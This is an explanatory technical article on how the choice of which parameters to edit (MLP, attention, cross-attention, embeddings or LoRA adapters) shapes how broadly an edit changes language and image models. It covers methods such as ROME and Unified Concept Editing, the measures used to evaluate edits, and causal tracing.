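# How the choice of which parameters to edit affects the breadth of behavioral change in language and image models

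## The parts of a model that can be edited, and how breadth is measured

Developers can change a trained neural network's behavior by altering only some of its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, and their choice of parameters affects how widely the change spreads. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion, an openly released model that generates images from written prompts, to stop producing images in Van Gogh's style. Training only the layers through which the prompt influences the image removed the style when a prompt named Van Gogh and left other artists' styles almost intact. Training the rest of the image network instead also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from images in other artists' styles.

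An edit site is the set of parameters that an edit may change, specified by component type and layer. The breadth of an edit is the range of inputs on which the edited model behaves differently from the original. An edit is prompt-specific if its effect appears only when the prompt mentions the edited thing, as with the version of Stable Diffusion that lost Van Gogh's style only when the prompt named him.

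The choice of which parameters to edit can be expected to matter because an edit usually comes with very few examples, often a single sentence. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these examples leave the model's behavior on every other input undetermined. Many parameter settings fit the examples equally well but produce different behavior on other inputs. Restricting the change to one layer rules out solutions that need changes in other layers, but it does not determine which of the remaining solutions training finds. That also depends on the training procedure, which Ye and colleagues argue can override the effect of a carefully designed restriction.

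### Inside a language model

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers built to the same design. The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in an embedding table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. That vector is the starting point of the token's running representation. Each layer then adds two contributions to it, one from attention and one from a small network called an MLP. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the representation *h* of token *i* after layer *l* is

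$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *a* is the output of attention and *m* the output of the MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's representation into a probability for each possible next token.

Attention moves information between tokens using four weight matrices. The query matrix turns the current token's representation into a query vector. The key and value matrices turn the representations of that token and all earlier ones into key and value vectors. The layer scores each token by how closely its key matches the current query, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the value vectors in those proportions. The output matrix then maps the mixture back into the running representation.

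The MLP processes each token position separately. Its up-projection expands the representation into a longer vector, a nonlinear function σ suppresses some of the entries, and its down-projection compresses what is left to the original width:

$$m = W_{down}\,\sigma(W_{up}\,x)$$

Here *x* is the running representation after attention has added to it, rescaled to a standard size. Each entry of the longer vector controls how much of one column of the down-projection the layer adds to the running representation. Many recent models have a third MLP matrix, the gate, whose output multiplies that of the up-projection entry by entry. An edit can therefore target only part of the MLP. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), for instance, treats training all three matrices and training only the gate and up-projection as separate options.

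### Inside an image generator

A text-to-image diffusion model combines a language component with an image component. In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder, itself a transformer, turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors. A denoising network then starts from random noise and produces a picture over many steps. At each step, the network uses the prompt vectors to predict the remaining noise, and the program removes some of it. The denoising happens on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

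The denoising network contains two kinds of attention. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from positions in the image, so one part of a picture can influence another. In cross-attention, the queries come from the image, while the keys and values come from the text encoder's vectors. Gandikota and colleagues showed the difference using two similar pictures of cars generated from different prompts. Self-attention contributed to the car's features whether or not the prompt contained the word "car", while cross-attention's contribution depended on the word. The main candidates for editing in an image generator are therefore the text encoder, the cross-attention matrices and the remaining weights of the denoising network.

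### Ways to change a trained model

Full fine-tuning continues training with every parameter free to change. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that means 175 billion numbers. Model editing is meant to produce a much narrower result, typically one new fact, and usually alters only a few matrices. ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced, calculates a change to the down-projection of a single MLP. The change has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of one vector.

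LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, lies between these two. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing a weight matrix *W* and training a small addition to it, commonly called an adapter:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The developer chooses a small rank *r*, and the constant α scales the addition. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, the developer can add the scaled product into *W*, so the edited model has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed.

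GPT-3's running representation has 12,288 entries, so one query matrix has 12,288 × 12,288, or about 151 million, weights. A rank-4 adapter on that matrix has 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 trainable parameters, fewer than one for every 1,500 weights in the matrix. The MLP expands the representation fourfold, so its down-projection has about 604 million weights, and a rank-4 adapter on it has 245,760 trainable parameters. At the same rank, the adapter on the MLP matrix therefore has two and a half times as many trainable parameters as the one on the query matrix.

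### Four measures

Most measures of breadth come from research on single facts, where it is fairly clear what an edit should and shouldn't change. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides possible inputs into those inside an edit's scope, where a perfect edit always produces the new answer, and those outside it, where a perfect edit leaves the model's output unchanged. Reliability is how often the edit works on the exact prompt it was made for. Generalization is how often it also works on paraphrases and other inputs it should cover. Specificity, which many papers call locality, is how well the model keeps its old outputs on inputs outside the scope. Forgetting is a loss of performance on tasks outside the training data.

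*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) explains the fact tests with an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Adding a test of forgetting gives four measures, which apply to this edit as follows.

| Measure | Test input | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "The Eiffel Tower is in" | Rome |
| Generalization | "The location of the Eiffel Tower is" | Rome |
| Specificity | "The Louvre is in" | Paris, as before |
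| Forgetting | A set of school mathematics problems | As many correct solutions as before |

Yao and colleagues define specificity as the rate at which the edited model repeats the original model's output, so an old mistake that survives the edit counts as a success. Tests of forgetting instead count correct answers. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice exam questions and translation to compare edit sites. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five standard benchmarks, including one that tests whether the model can work out what a pronoun refers to, because damage to such abilities can build up over a long series of edits.

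Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, turned the three fact measures into scores based on probabilities. Let *s* be the subject (the Eiffel Tower), *r* the relation ("is in") and *o* the new, false answer (Rome). Let *p* be a probability under the original model and *p*\* the same probability after the edit. The rewrite score, which measures reliability, is the share of the possible increase that the edit achieved:

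$$\text{Rewrite} = \frac{p^*(o \mid s, r) - p(o \mid s, r)}{1 - p(o \mid s, r)}$$

The paraphrase score puts a rewording *r′* in place of the relation and averages over several rewordings:

$$\text{Paraphrase} = \frac{p^*(o \mid s, r') - p(o \mid s, r')}{1 - p(o \mid s, r')}$$

The neighborhood score, which measures specificity, puts a similar subject *s′* (the Louvre) in place of the edited one:

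$$\text{Neighborhood} = 1 - \frac{|p^*(o \mid s', r) - p(o \mid s', r)|}{0.5 + |p(o \mid s', r) - 0.5|}$$

The denominator of the neighborhood score is the largest change the starting probability allows, so a score of 1 means no change and 0 means the largest possible change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edit raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.95 on the original prompt, from 0.02 to 0.51 on the paraphrase, and from 0.01 to 0.30 for the Louvre. The rewrite score is then 0.95, the paraphrase score is 0.50, and the neighborhood score is 0.71.

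Scores with the same name can be calculated differently. Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a widely used collection of 21,919 deliberately false facts, and they calculate their scores by counting the cases that pass. A neighbor passes if its true answer is still more probable than the new one. In the invented example, the Louvre would pass as long as the probability of "Paris" stayed above 0.30, however far it had fallen.

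The choice of test inputs matters at least as much as the formula, because spillover concentrates near the edited subject and a random sample of facts mostly misses it. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. With the same method, the share of cases that passed on facts about similar subjects fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

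Neighbor tests can also miss changes to other facts about the edited subject. Ye and colleagues tested MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several middle layers, on three recent language models. The edited models gave the new answer to 70% to 75% of questions about a different property of the edited subject, and to 18% to 21% of questions about the same property of a different subject. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome could still place the Louvre in Paris but answer "Rome" when asked who designed the Eiffel Tower.

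Paraphrase tests also overstate how broadly some edits apply, because most paraphrases keep the subject's name and reword only the rest. Yao and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. It scored 94.9% on ordinary paraphrases from one standard dataset, but 37.4% when the question used another name for the subject. They include this second test under "portability", along with reversed questions and questions that need a further step of reasoning. An edit can thus be too narrow, failing when the subject goes by another name, and also too broad, affecting almost any question that contains the original name.

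### What a fair comparison holds equal

An edit to a model's MLPs might change its behavior more broadly than an edit to its attention matrices. To attribute this to where the edits were made, one has to rule out differences in success on the target, the number of trainable parameters, the size of the update, the depth of the layer, the learning rate and the data.

Success comes first on that list because an edit that fails at its task usually looks harmless. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. They then tested it on other facts it could recall before training. Training only the attention matrices left accuracy on those facts at 93.1%, compared with 78.2% for training only the MLPs. But the attention-only model learned 1.0% of the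 new facts, while the MLP-only model learned 94.1%. Training only the MLP down-projections taught the model 8.6% of the new facts and left accuracy on the old ones at 91.8%. Training the gate and up-projections together taught it 24.2% of the new facts and left accuracy on the old ones at 88.3%. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on how much the model learned, regardless of which matrices were trained. Their figures support this conclusion better than the view that attention is a safer place to store facts.

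The number of trainable parameters differs between sites by default, as the GPT-3 example shows. One way to correct for this is to match the totals. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares rank-256 attention adapters (about 0.25 billion trainable parameters) with rank-128 MLP adapters (about 0.24 billion) on an eight-billion-parameter model. The MLP adapters still learned the training task better. Another way is to divide the effect by the parameter count. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), Liu, Lu and colleagues write new facts into the rounding gaps of compressed models. They report 130 bits of new knowledge per million trainable parameters in the gate and up-projections and 72 in the down-projections. Division is a rougher correction because it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the count.

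Editing only a few parameters can still make a large change. Meng and colleagues tested two forms of single-layer fine-tuning, one unrestricted and one with a cap on how far any weight could move. On GPT-2 XL, the capped form passed 48.7% of paraphrase tests and 70.3% of neighbor tests, while the unrestricted form passed 87.9% and 40.4%. Other settings may account for part of the gap, but a cap on the update can evidently turn a broad edit into a narrow one. A study that caps the change at one site but not at another will therefore find a difference that has little to do with either site.

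Depth can vary independently of component type. When Hase and colleagues applied ROME at different layers of GPT-J, always in the MLP, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores across 652 facts. The last layer probably produced much of that variation, because the average score was above 96% at every other tested layer. Even so, the choice of layer mattered enough that comparing a late attention layer with an early MLP layer tests the effects of depth and component type together.

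The learning rate sets how much training changes the parameters at each step, and using the same rate everywhere can favor some conditions over others. Thinking Machines searched for the best rate separately in each condition and found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times that for full fine-tuning. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-tested ten LoRA methods in a common setup with thorough tuning and concluded that badly chosen rates had made some of them look better than the original LoRA. Badly chosen rates could also distort comparisons between editing sites.

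The content and order of the training data both affect how broadly a model's behavior changes. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Accuracy on real places fell by 38 to 41 points when the invented places had city-like names and by about 4 points when they had random codes for names, although the model learned the new facts fully in both cases. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning the same parameters of the same model on a batch of edits. Training on each edit until the model had learned it before moving to the next gave generalization scores of 67.2% and 52.6% on two datasets, while cycling through all the edits repeatedly gave 91.8% and 75.1%.

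No experiment can equalize all of these factors, because matching one can prevent matching another. An attention adapter needs a higher rank than an MLP adapter to have the same number of parameters, and a site that learns slowly may need a larger update to reach the same level of success. A study can only be expected to match the factors most likely to produce its result and report the others.

Some of the evidence comes from reasoning about the model's structure, and some comes from looking for where the model stores a fact. Researchers do the latter mainly by causal tracing, in which they restore internal activations one place at a time in a corrupted run to see which ones bring back the right answer. The most direct experiments make the same edit at different sites, in image generators and in language models, or train only the embeddings. Other researchers vary where they place adapters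 and measure what the model learns and forgets, or analyze trained adapters to study why narrow training sometimes changes behavior broadly. Stress tests use unusual prompts and further training to check whether an edit that looked complete actually was.

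## What the structure of a model implies about each edit site

Nearly all the weights that developers edit belong to matrices that multiply an input vector. This makes it possible to work out which inputs an edit can affect before anyone trains anything. If a matrix *W* turns an input *x* into *Wx*, and an edit adds a matrix *D* to *W*, the new output is

$$(W + D)x = Wx + Dx$$

Adding a matrix *D* to a layer's weight matrix changes the layer's output for an input *x* by *Dx*, so the output stays the same when *Dx* is zero. If *Dx* is zero for every input that the edited matrices receive while the model processes a prompt, the model's final output for that prompt also stays the same. The first edited layer produces its original output, so the next one receives its original input, and so on up to the last layer.

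The simplest *D* has rank one. It is the product of a column vector *u* and a row vector *v*ᵀ, which gives

$$Dx = u\,(v^{T}x)$$

The change always points in the direction *u*, and its size depends on the overlap between *v* and the input. The edit has no effect on inputs at right angles to *v*. A LoRA adapter works the same way with *r* directions. The rows of *A* determine which inputs it responds to, and the columns of *B* determine what it can add to the output.

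A rank-4 adapter on one of GPT-3's query matrices responds to only four of 12,288 input directions. But a typical input has some component in almost every direction, so *Dx* is rarely exactly zero. The breadth of an edit therefore depends on how large *Dx* is across the inputs the site receives.

### The inputs at each site

| Edit site | Input *x* |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | Text vectors of the prompt |
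| Cross-attention queries | Image features |
| Self-attention and convolutions in an image generator | Image features |
| Attention queries, keys and values in a language model | Every token's running representation |
| MLP up-projection and gate | Every token's running representation, after attention |
| MLP down-projection | The longer vector inside the MLP, for every token |
| One row of the embedding table | The identity of one token |

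Stable Diffusion uses the same text vectors at every denoising step, so an edit to the cross-attention keys or values produces the same *Dx* for a given prompt, whatever the picture looks like so far. According to a theorem in *TRACE* (2025), if an edit gives one word the same keys and values as a neutral word in every cross-attention layer and at every step, the edited model generates exactly the picture that the original would have generated for the neutral word.

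The other matrices in the denoising network receive image features, as do its convolutions, which combine each position in a picture with its neighbors. The prompt affects these features only through its effect on the picture. An edit that responds to swirling brushstrokes can therefore act on any picture that contains them, even if the prompt never mentions Van Gogh. This fits the broader loss of style that Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues found when they trained the image network outside cross-attention.

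Language models have no comparable division. The attention matrices and the MLP up-projection receive nearly the same vector, differing only by what attention has just added. The *Dx* argument therefore gives little reason to expect an attention edit to be narrower than an MLP edit. Evidence for such a difference would have to come from what the model does with *Dx* afterwards, or from what training puts into *D*.

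Edits to embeddings have the most restricted effects. The embedding table has one row per token, and the model looks up a row only when its token appears in the text, so changing a row affects only texts that contain that token. It affects all of those texts, including ones where the word has another meaning. The restriction does not hold in models such as GPT-2, which also use the table to score possible next tokens. In those models, changing a row can alter how likely the model is to produce that token in any text.

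### The rank-one edit of an MLP

In ROME, Meng and colleagues treat the down-projection as a memory of key–value pairs. The key is the longer vector inside the MLP, and the value is what the down-projection returns for it. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.)

The key *k*\* for a subject such as the Space Needle is the average of the vectors at the name's last token when the name follows each of 50 short random texts. The value *v*\* is found by searching for a vector that makes the model predict the new answer when the MLP outputs it at that token. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a".

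The remaining step is to find a *D* for which (*W* + *D*)*k*\* = *v*\*. In GPT-2 XL the down-projection has 1,600 × 6,400 weights, or about 10 million, and this requirement supplies only 1,600 equations. The solution with the smallest change to the weights, measured by the sum of squares, is

$$D = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{T}}{k_*^{T}k_*}$$

The smallest weight change that gives the key *k*\* a new output is a rank-one edit, which changes the output for every input in proportion to its overlap with *k*\*. Other keys may overlap heavily with *k*\*, so even this edit can cause large changes elsewhere.

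ROME instead minimizes the disturbance to what the layer already stores. Let the columns of *K* be the existing keys and those of *V* their values. If *W* already minimizes the squared error between *WK* and *V*, then *WKK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ. Minimizing the same error for a new matrix *Ŵ*, with the added condition *Ŵk*\* = *v*\*, gives

$$\hat{W}KK^{T} = VK^{T} + \Lambda k_*^{T}$$

where Λ is a vector of Lagrange multipliers, one for each equation in the condition. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing *C* for *KK*ᵀ gives the ROME update:

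$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

Meng and colleagues estimate *C*, the covariance matrix of the keys, from a sample of Wikipedia text. It is large in directions that many keys share, and its inverse turns the edit away from those directions. Any other key *k* receives this share of the change:

$$p(k) = \frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

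A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the edited key be (1, 0) and a neighboring key be (0.8, 0.6). Without *C*, the neighbor's share is simply the overlap between the two vectors, 0.80. Now let *C* be the neighbor times its own transpose, plus 0.1 times the identity matrix *I*, which stands for other inputs spread evenly over all directions:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.74 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.46 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \frac{1}{0.11}\begin{pmatrix} 0.46 \\ -0.48 \end{pmatrix}$$

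Without the common factor, the overlap with the edited key is 0.46 and the overlap with the neighbor is 0.8 × 0.46 − 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.08. The neighbor's share falls to 0.08 / 0.46, or about 0.17, while the edited key still receives the full change.

Using *C* protects the kinds of input that went into it but can expose others. The input (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key, so the simpler update does not affect it. With *C*, it receives −0.48 / 0.46, or about −1.04, times the change.

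Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same share *p* and measured it in several families of language models, including GPT-2, Llama and Pythia. The share *p* is zero only if two keys are at right angles after a rescaling that evens out their covariance. They found overlapping keys in every layer of every model they examined, with less overlap in larger models. Most pairs had a share close to zero, but the distribution had heavy tails, and a few pairs overlapped strongly. A single edit can therefore leave most facts nearly untouched while substantially changing a few. Hu, Cao and colleagues also show that these disturbances can accumulate over many edits.

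The choice of key also explains how an edit to one fact can affect other facts about the same subject. A GPT model processes text from left to right, so at the last token of "The Eiffel Tower", the MLP receives the same vector whether the text continues "is in" or "was designed by". A ROME edit therefore makes the same change in both cases, and only later processing can keep the new location out of an answer about the designer. This may be why the MEMIT-edited models in Ye and colleagues' tests so often gave the new answer to questions about a different property. A different name for the tower produces a different key, which may overlap too little with the edited one for the edit to work.

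Treating an MLP as a memory has some mathematical support. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an MLP's output equals a weighted sum of its outputs on a set of examples, where the weights are the same kind of covariance-adjusted overlap. This holds for any MLP, as long as the examples are varied enough for the covariance matrix to have an inverse, so the result can't show that a trained model stores a particular fact in a particular MLP.

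### The same calculation in cross-attention

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, solve nearly the same problem for the key and value matrices of cross-attention. Let *E* be the set of concepts to edit and *P* the set to preserve, with each concept represented by a text vector *c*. For each edited concept, the developer chooses a replacement. To erase the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, for example, the replacement can be "art", and the target output *v*\* is then what the original matrix produces for "art". The method minimizes

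$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{old}c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum pulls edited concepts toward their targets, and the second penalizes changes to preserved ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the new matrix directly, with no training:

$$W = \Big(W^{old}C + \sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^*c_i^{T}\Big)\Big(C + \sum_{c_i \in E} c_ic_i^{T}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad C = \sum_{c_j \in P} c_jc_j^{T}$$

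The connection with ROME is clearest for a single edited concept *c*. Let *s* = *c*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*c*. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one then gives

$$D = \frac{s}{1+s}\cdot\frac{(v^* - W^{old}c)\,(C^{-1}c)^{T}}{c^{T}C^{-1}c}$$

This is the ROME update multiplied by a number below one. ROME produces the new output exactly, while Unified Concept Editing allows a small error on the target to reduce disturbance. With the vectors from the two-dimensional example, *s* is about 4.2. The target receives 81% of the change and the neighbor 14%, so the neighbor-to-target ratio is still 0.17.

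*C* has an inverse only if the preserved concepts cover every direction. Gandikota (2024) guarantees this in its supplement by adding a preserved vector along each coordinate axis, which has the same role as 0.1*I* in the example. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a similar term in its version of the objective.

The two methods differ mainly in where *C* comes from. ROME uses a sample of general text, while Unified Concept Editing lets the developer list what to protect. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, 2026) instead uses the covariance of retained concepts to choose which direction to remove from the value vectors.

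A longer list of preserved concepts leaves less room for the edit. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires *Dc* to be exactly zero for these concepts, which confines the edit to directions that none of them use. The number of such directions is the number of entries in a text vector minus the number of independent concepts on the list. Text vectors in the first versions of Stable Diffusion have 768 entries, so 768 independent concepts would leave no room. *SPEED* therefore calculates an erasure without protection, measures the size of *Dc* for each concept, and protects only those for which it is above average.

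A shortage of free directions may help explain a limit that Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues found on how many artists can be erased from an image model. When they erased some of 1,000 artists while preserving the rest, a standard score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 31.3 in the original model to 30.1 after 100 erasures and 21.1 after 500. Their own explanation is that the model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities.

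### Where attention looks and what it writes

The four attention matrices affect the output in different ways. For one position, the value vectors combine into the mixture

$$o = \sum_j a_j\,W_v x_j$$

where the query and key matrices determine the proportions *a*. Adding *D* to the value matrix adds a contribution *a*ⱼ*Dx*ⱼ for each token *j*. The proportions stay the same, so a token contributes new content according to the attention it already received. An edit to the output matrix also changes what the layer writes, but it acts on the finished mixture.

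Editing the query or key matrix changes only the proportions in which attention mixes the value vectors. Within that layer, the edit can bring out or suppress content that the value vectors already carry, but it can't create new content. Because the proportions sum to one, raising one token's share also lowers the shares of other tokens. If there are only two tokens and their scores are equal, each receives half the attention. Raising one score by 1 changes the split to 73% and 27%, so the other token's contribution falls by almost half. Changing only the first token's value vector would not affect the second token's contribution.

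In image generators, keys roughly control layout and values control content. *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023) keeps the cross-attention proportions close to those of the original image to preserve its structure while changing its content. Upman, following an earlier erasure method called AdaVD, describes the values as a visual "what" pathway. Unified Concept Editing changes both keys and values, so an erased name takes on the replacement's influence over layout as well as its content.

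### Which weights learn first

We can know what each matrix is able to do without knowing which ones training will use. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) studies this with a small artificial task. Each text is a sequence of characters in which a "trigger" character appears repeatedly. Half the time, the trigger is followed by a target character that changes from text to text, and the other half by a noise character that is the same in every text. The text ends with the trigger, and the model predicts what comes next. It can predict the noise character from the trigger alone, but it has to look back through the text to find the target.

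A trained two-layer transformer predicted the noise token about half the time, in line with its training data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second layer's MLP, the model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98. The MLP had learned the fixed association, while attention had learned to find the target earlier in the context.

Their theory attributes this split to differences in learning speed. They analyze a simplified one-layer model in which all the trainable matrices start at zero. After one training step, the feed-forward matrix (a linear stand-in for the MLP) clearly favors the noise token. At the same learning rate, the attention value matrix favors it about *N* times less, where *N* is the number of ordinary tokens in the vocabulary. This weaker signal is reliable only with on the order of *N* examples. The query and key matrices, which the analysis merges into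 one, do not change in this step. A second theorem shows that once the feed-forward matrix has learned the noise association, attention begins to favor positions where the target follows the trigger.

Attention can also learn the fixed association when a model has no feed-forward layers. Chen and colleagues found that the value matrix in such models stored both kinds of information, with the noise association in a separate rank-one part. They prove this for a simplified case with two possible targets. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) finds that a single matrix and an MLP can each store a number of associations nearly proportional to its parameter count. The split between attention and feed-forward layers therefore seems to result more from learning speed than from any inability of attention to store associations.

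Chen and colleagues saw related behavior in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. Given "Madrid is located in", the model assigned "the" a probability of 50% and "Spain" 8%. After they replaced some MLP weights with low-rank approximations, these probabilities changed to 3% and 30%. Removing part of what the MLPs had learned raised the probability of the correct country, which fits poorly with the simple view that MLPs store facts and attention handles context. On school mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 46.1% when the prompt contained one worked example, but lowered it from 56.0% to 53.8% with eight.

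This theory suggests that when every weight is free to change, the MLPs will tend to be the first to learn a response that doesn't depend on context. The behavioral change may then be broad, because the response can appear wherever the triggering token does. Freezing the MLPs could slow this learning, but attention might still learn the same response. But the theory covers only the first steps of training from zero, while an edit starts from a model whose weights are already trained.

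Yao, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism*, study the attention matrices alone. The training signals for the query and key matrices each contain the other matrix as a factor, so when both matrices are close to zero, neither changes much. The signal for the value matrix contains the attention proportions, which sum to one, so the value matrix learns sooner. In a simplified model of fine-tuning, they find that the value matrix should have a much higher learning rate than the query and key matrices, and that the gap should grow as the model gets wider.

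Their experiments also favor the value matrix. They trained rank-8 adapters on a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, and measured accuracy on new examples:

| Matrices trained | RoBERTa-base | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 74.9% | 80.2% |
| Key | 73.3% | 66.0% |
| Value | 80.9% | 86.2% |
| Query and value | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Query, key and value | 82.7% | 87.1% |

Parameter counts don't explain the advantage of the value matrix. In RoBERTa-base the three matrices are the same size, and in Llama 3.1 8B the value matrix is only a quarter the size of the query matrix. On another task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the query and value scores in Llama differed by only 0.1 points.

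Yao, Qian and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gap between training and test error. The bound is lower for training the query and value matrices than for training all three. But it depends only on the number of trained parameters, so it would be equally low for query and key, a pair that performed worse in both models. Neither the bound nor the accuracy figures measure breadth, because the test examples come from the same task as the training examples.

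### Where the argument needs qualifying

Cross-attention edits change how a model responds to text vectors. The text encoder is a transformer, so the vector for one word also carries information about others. In "a Van Gogh painting of a farm", the vector for "farm" reflects the words before it. The *TRACE* theorem represents a concept by the vector of a single token, so an edit to that vector alone may leave traces of the concept in the vectors for the rest of the prompt.

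An edit can also miss prompts that describe a concept without naming it. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* reports that such paraphrases consistently get past edits calculated from a few short prompts. Conversely, an edit can affect other concepts with similar vectors. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues warn that an edit that makes a model depict doctors as women more often could do the same for teachers. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests for both problems, using about 10,000 varied prompts for each erased concept, translations into five languages, and closely related concepts, such as Minnie Mouse when Mickey Mouse is erased.

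Some text vectors reach cross-attention whatever the user writes. Stable Diffusion usually runs its denoising network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Its text encoder also places the same start token before every prompt. This token's vector never changes, because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. If *Dx* is not zero for these vectors, the edit affects every picture. Li and colleagues add a constraint that keeps the matrix's output for the start token unchanged.

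The separation between text and image also depends on the generator's design. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that Unified Concept Editing applies to any model with linear cross-attention projections. Stable Diffusion 3 instead processes text and image vectors together, and each layer updates the text vectors using information from the image. After the first layer, the inputs to its text matrices therefore depend on both the prompt and the image.

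Later layers can spread a local change. In a language model, attention can copy a change at one token to any later token, and an altered word in the output becomes part of the input for all later output. In an image generator, a small change at an early step alters the image features at every later step.

Later layers can also cancel a change or be unaffected by it. A model's most likely next token stays the same as long as the change is smaller than that token's lead over the alternatives. A nonzero *Dx* is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a change in behavior. *TRACE* bounds the effect on unrelated prompts, assuming that the network responds smoothly to changes in its parameters. The bound grows with the size of the edit, and the smoothness assumption covers all the parameters, so the bound gives no particular reason to prefer cross-attention.

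The training data further limits what an edit can affect. In plain gradient descent, each example changes a matrix by a multiple of δ*x*ᵀ, where *x* is the input and δ is an error signal from later in the model. The total change *D* can therefore respond only to directions that appeared in the training inputs. This holds only approximately for common optimizers, which rescale each weight separately. In cross-attention, these directions come from the text vectors of the training prompts, while in an MLP they come from every token in the training text, including words and punctuation that occur almost everywhere.

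Structure thus limits what an edit can touch, but within those limits the result depends on the training procedure and the data. Garcia and colleagues compared different methods of editing the same site, the MLP of a one-layer transformer. They changed 10% of the author–book facts stored in the model and gave each method a combined score for whether the edits succeeded, whether they carried over to paraphrases, and whether unedited facts stayed intact. Replacing the MLP with one trained on the revised facts scored 0.999. The best existing method they tested, AlphaEdit, which calculates a change to the MLP's weights, scored 0.550.

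## Whether finding where knowledge is stored shows where to edit

Researchers can try to change the same fact by editing a language model in many different places. An obvious way to choose a place is to find where the model stores the fact and edit it there. This assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Several research groups have tested that assumption since 2022.

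### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find the internal activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. The method runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the activations at every token and layer.
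2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model loses information about which building the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but replace the activation at one token and one layer with the saved clean version. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The tracing effect of that activation is the amount of probability that restoring it brings back:

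$$\text{effect} = p_{restored}(o) - p_{corrupted}(o)$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps the effects across the whole prompt. In an example from Hase and colleagues, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.47 (a hypothetical figure), the effect would be about 0.47, or about half of what the noise had removed. Researchers usually restore several neighboring layers at once, which blurs the map somewhat.

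Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the running representation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP output at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

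"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also describes a test that restored a clean activation while holding the later MLPs at their corrupted outputs. Restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer helped recover the answer, while restoring those in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding attention at its corrupted outputs instead did not produce this pattern. Clean information about the subject apparently had to pass through the middle MLPs to help produce the answer.

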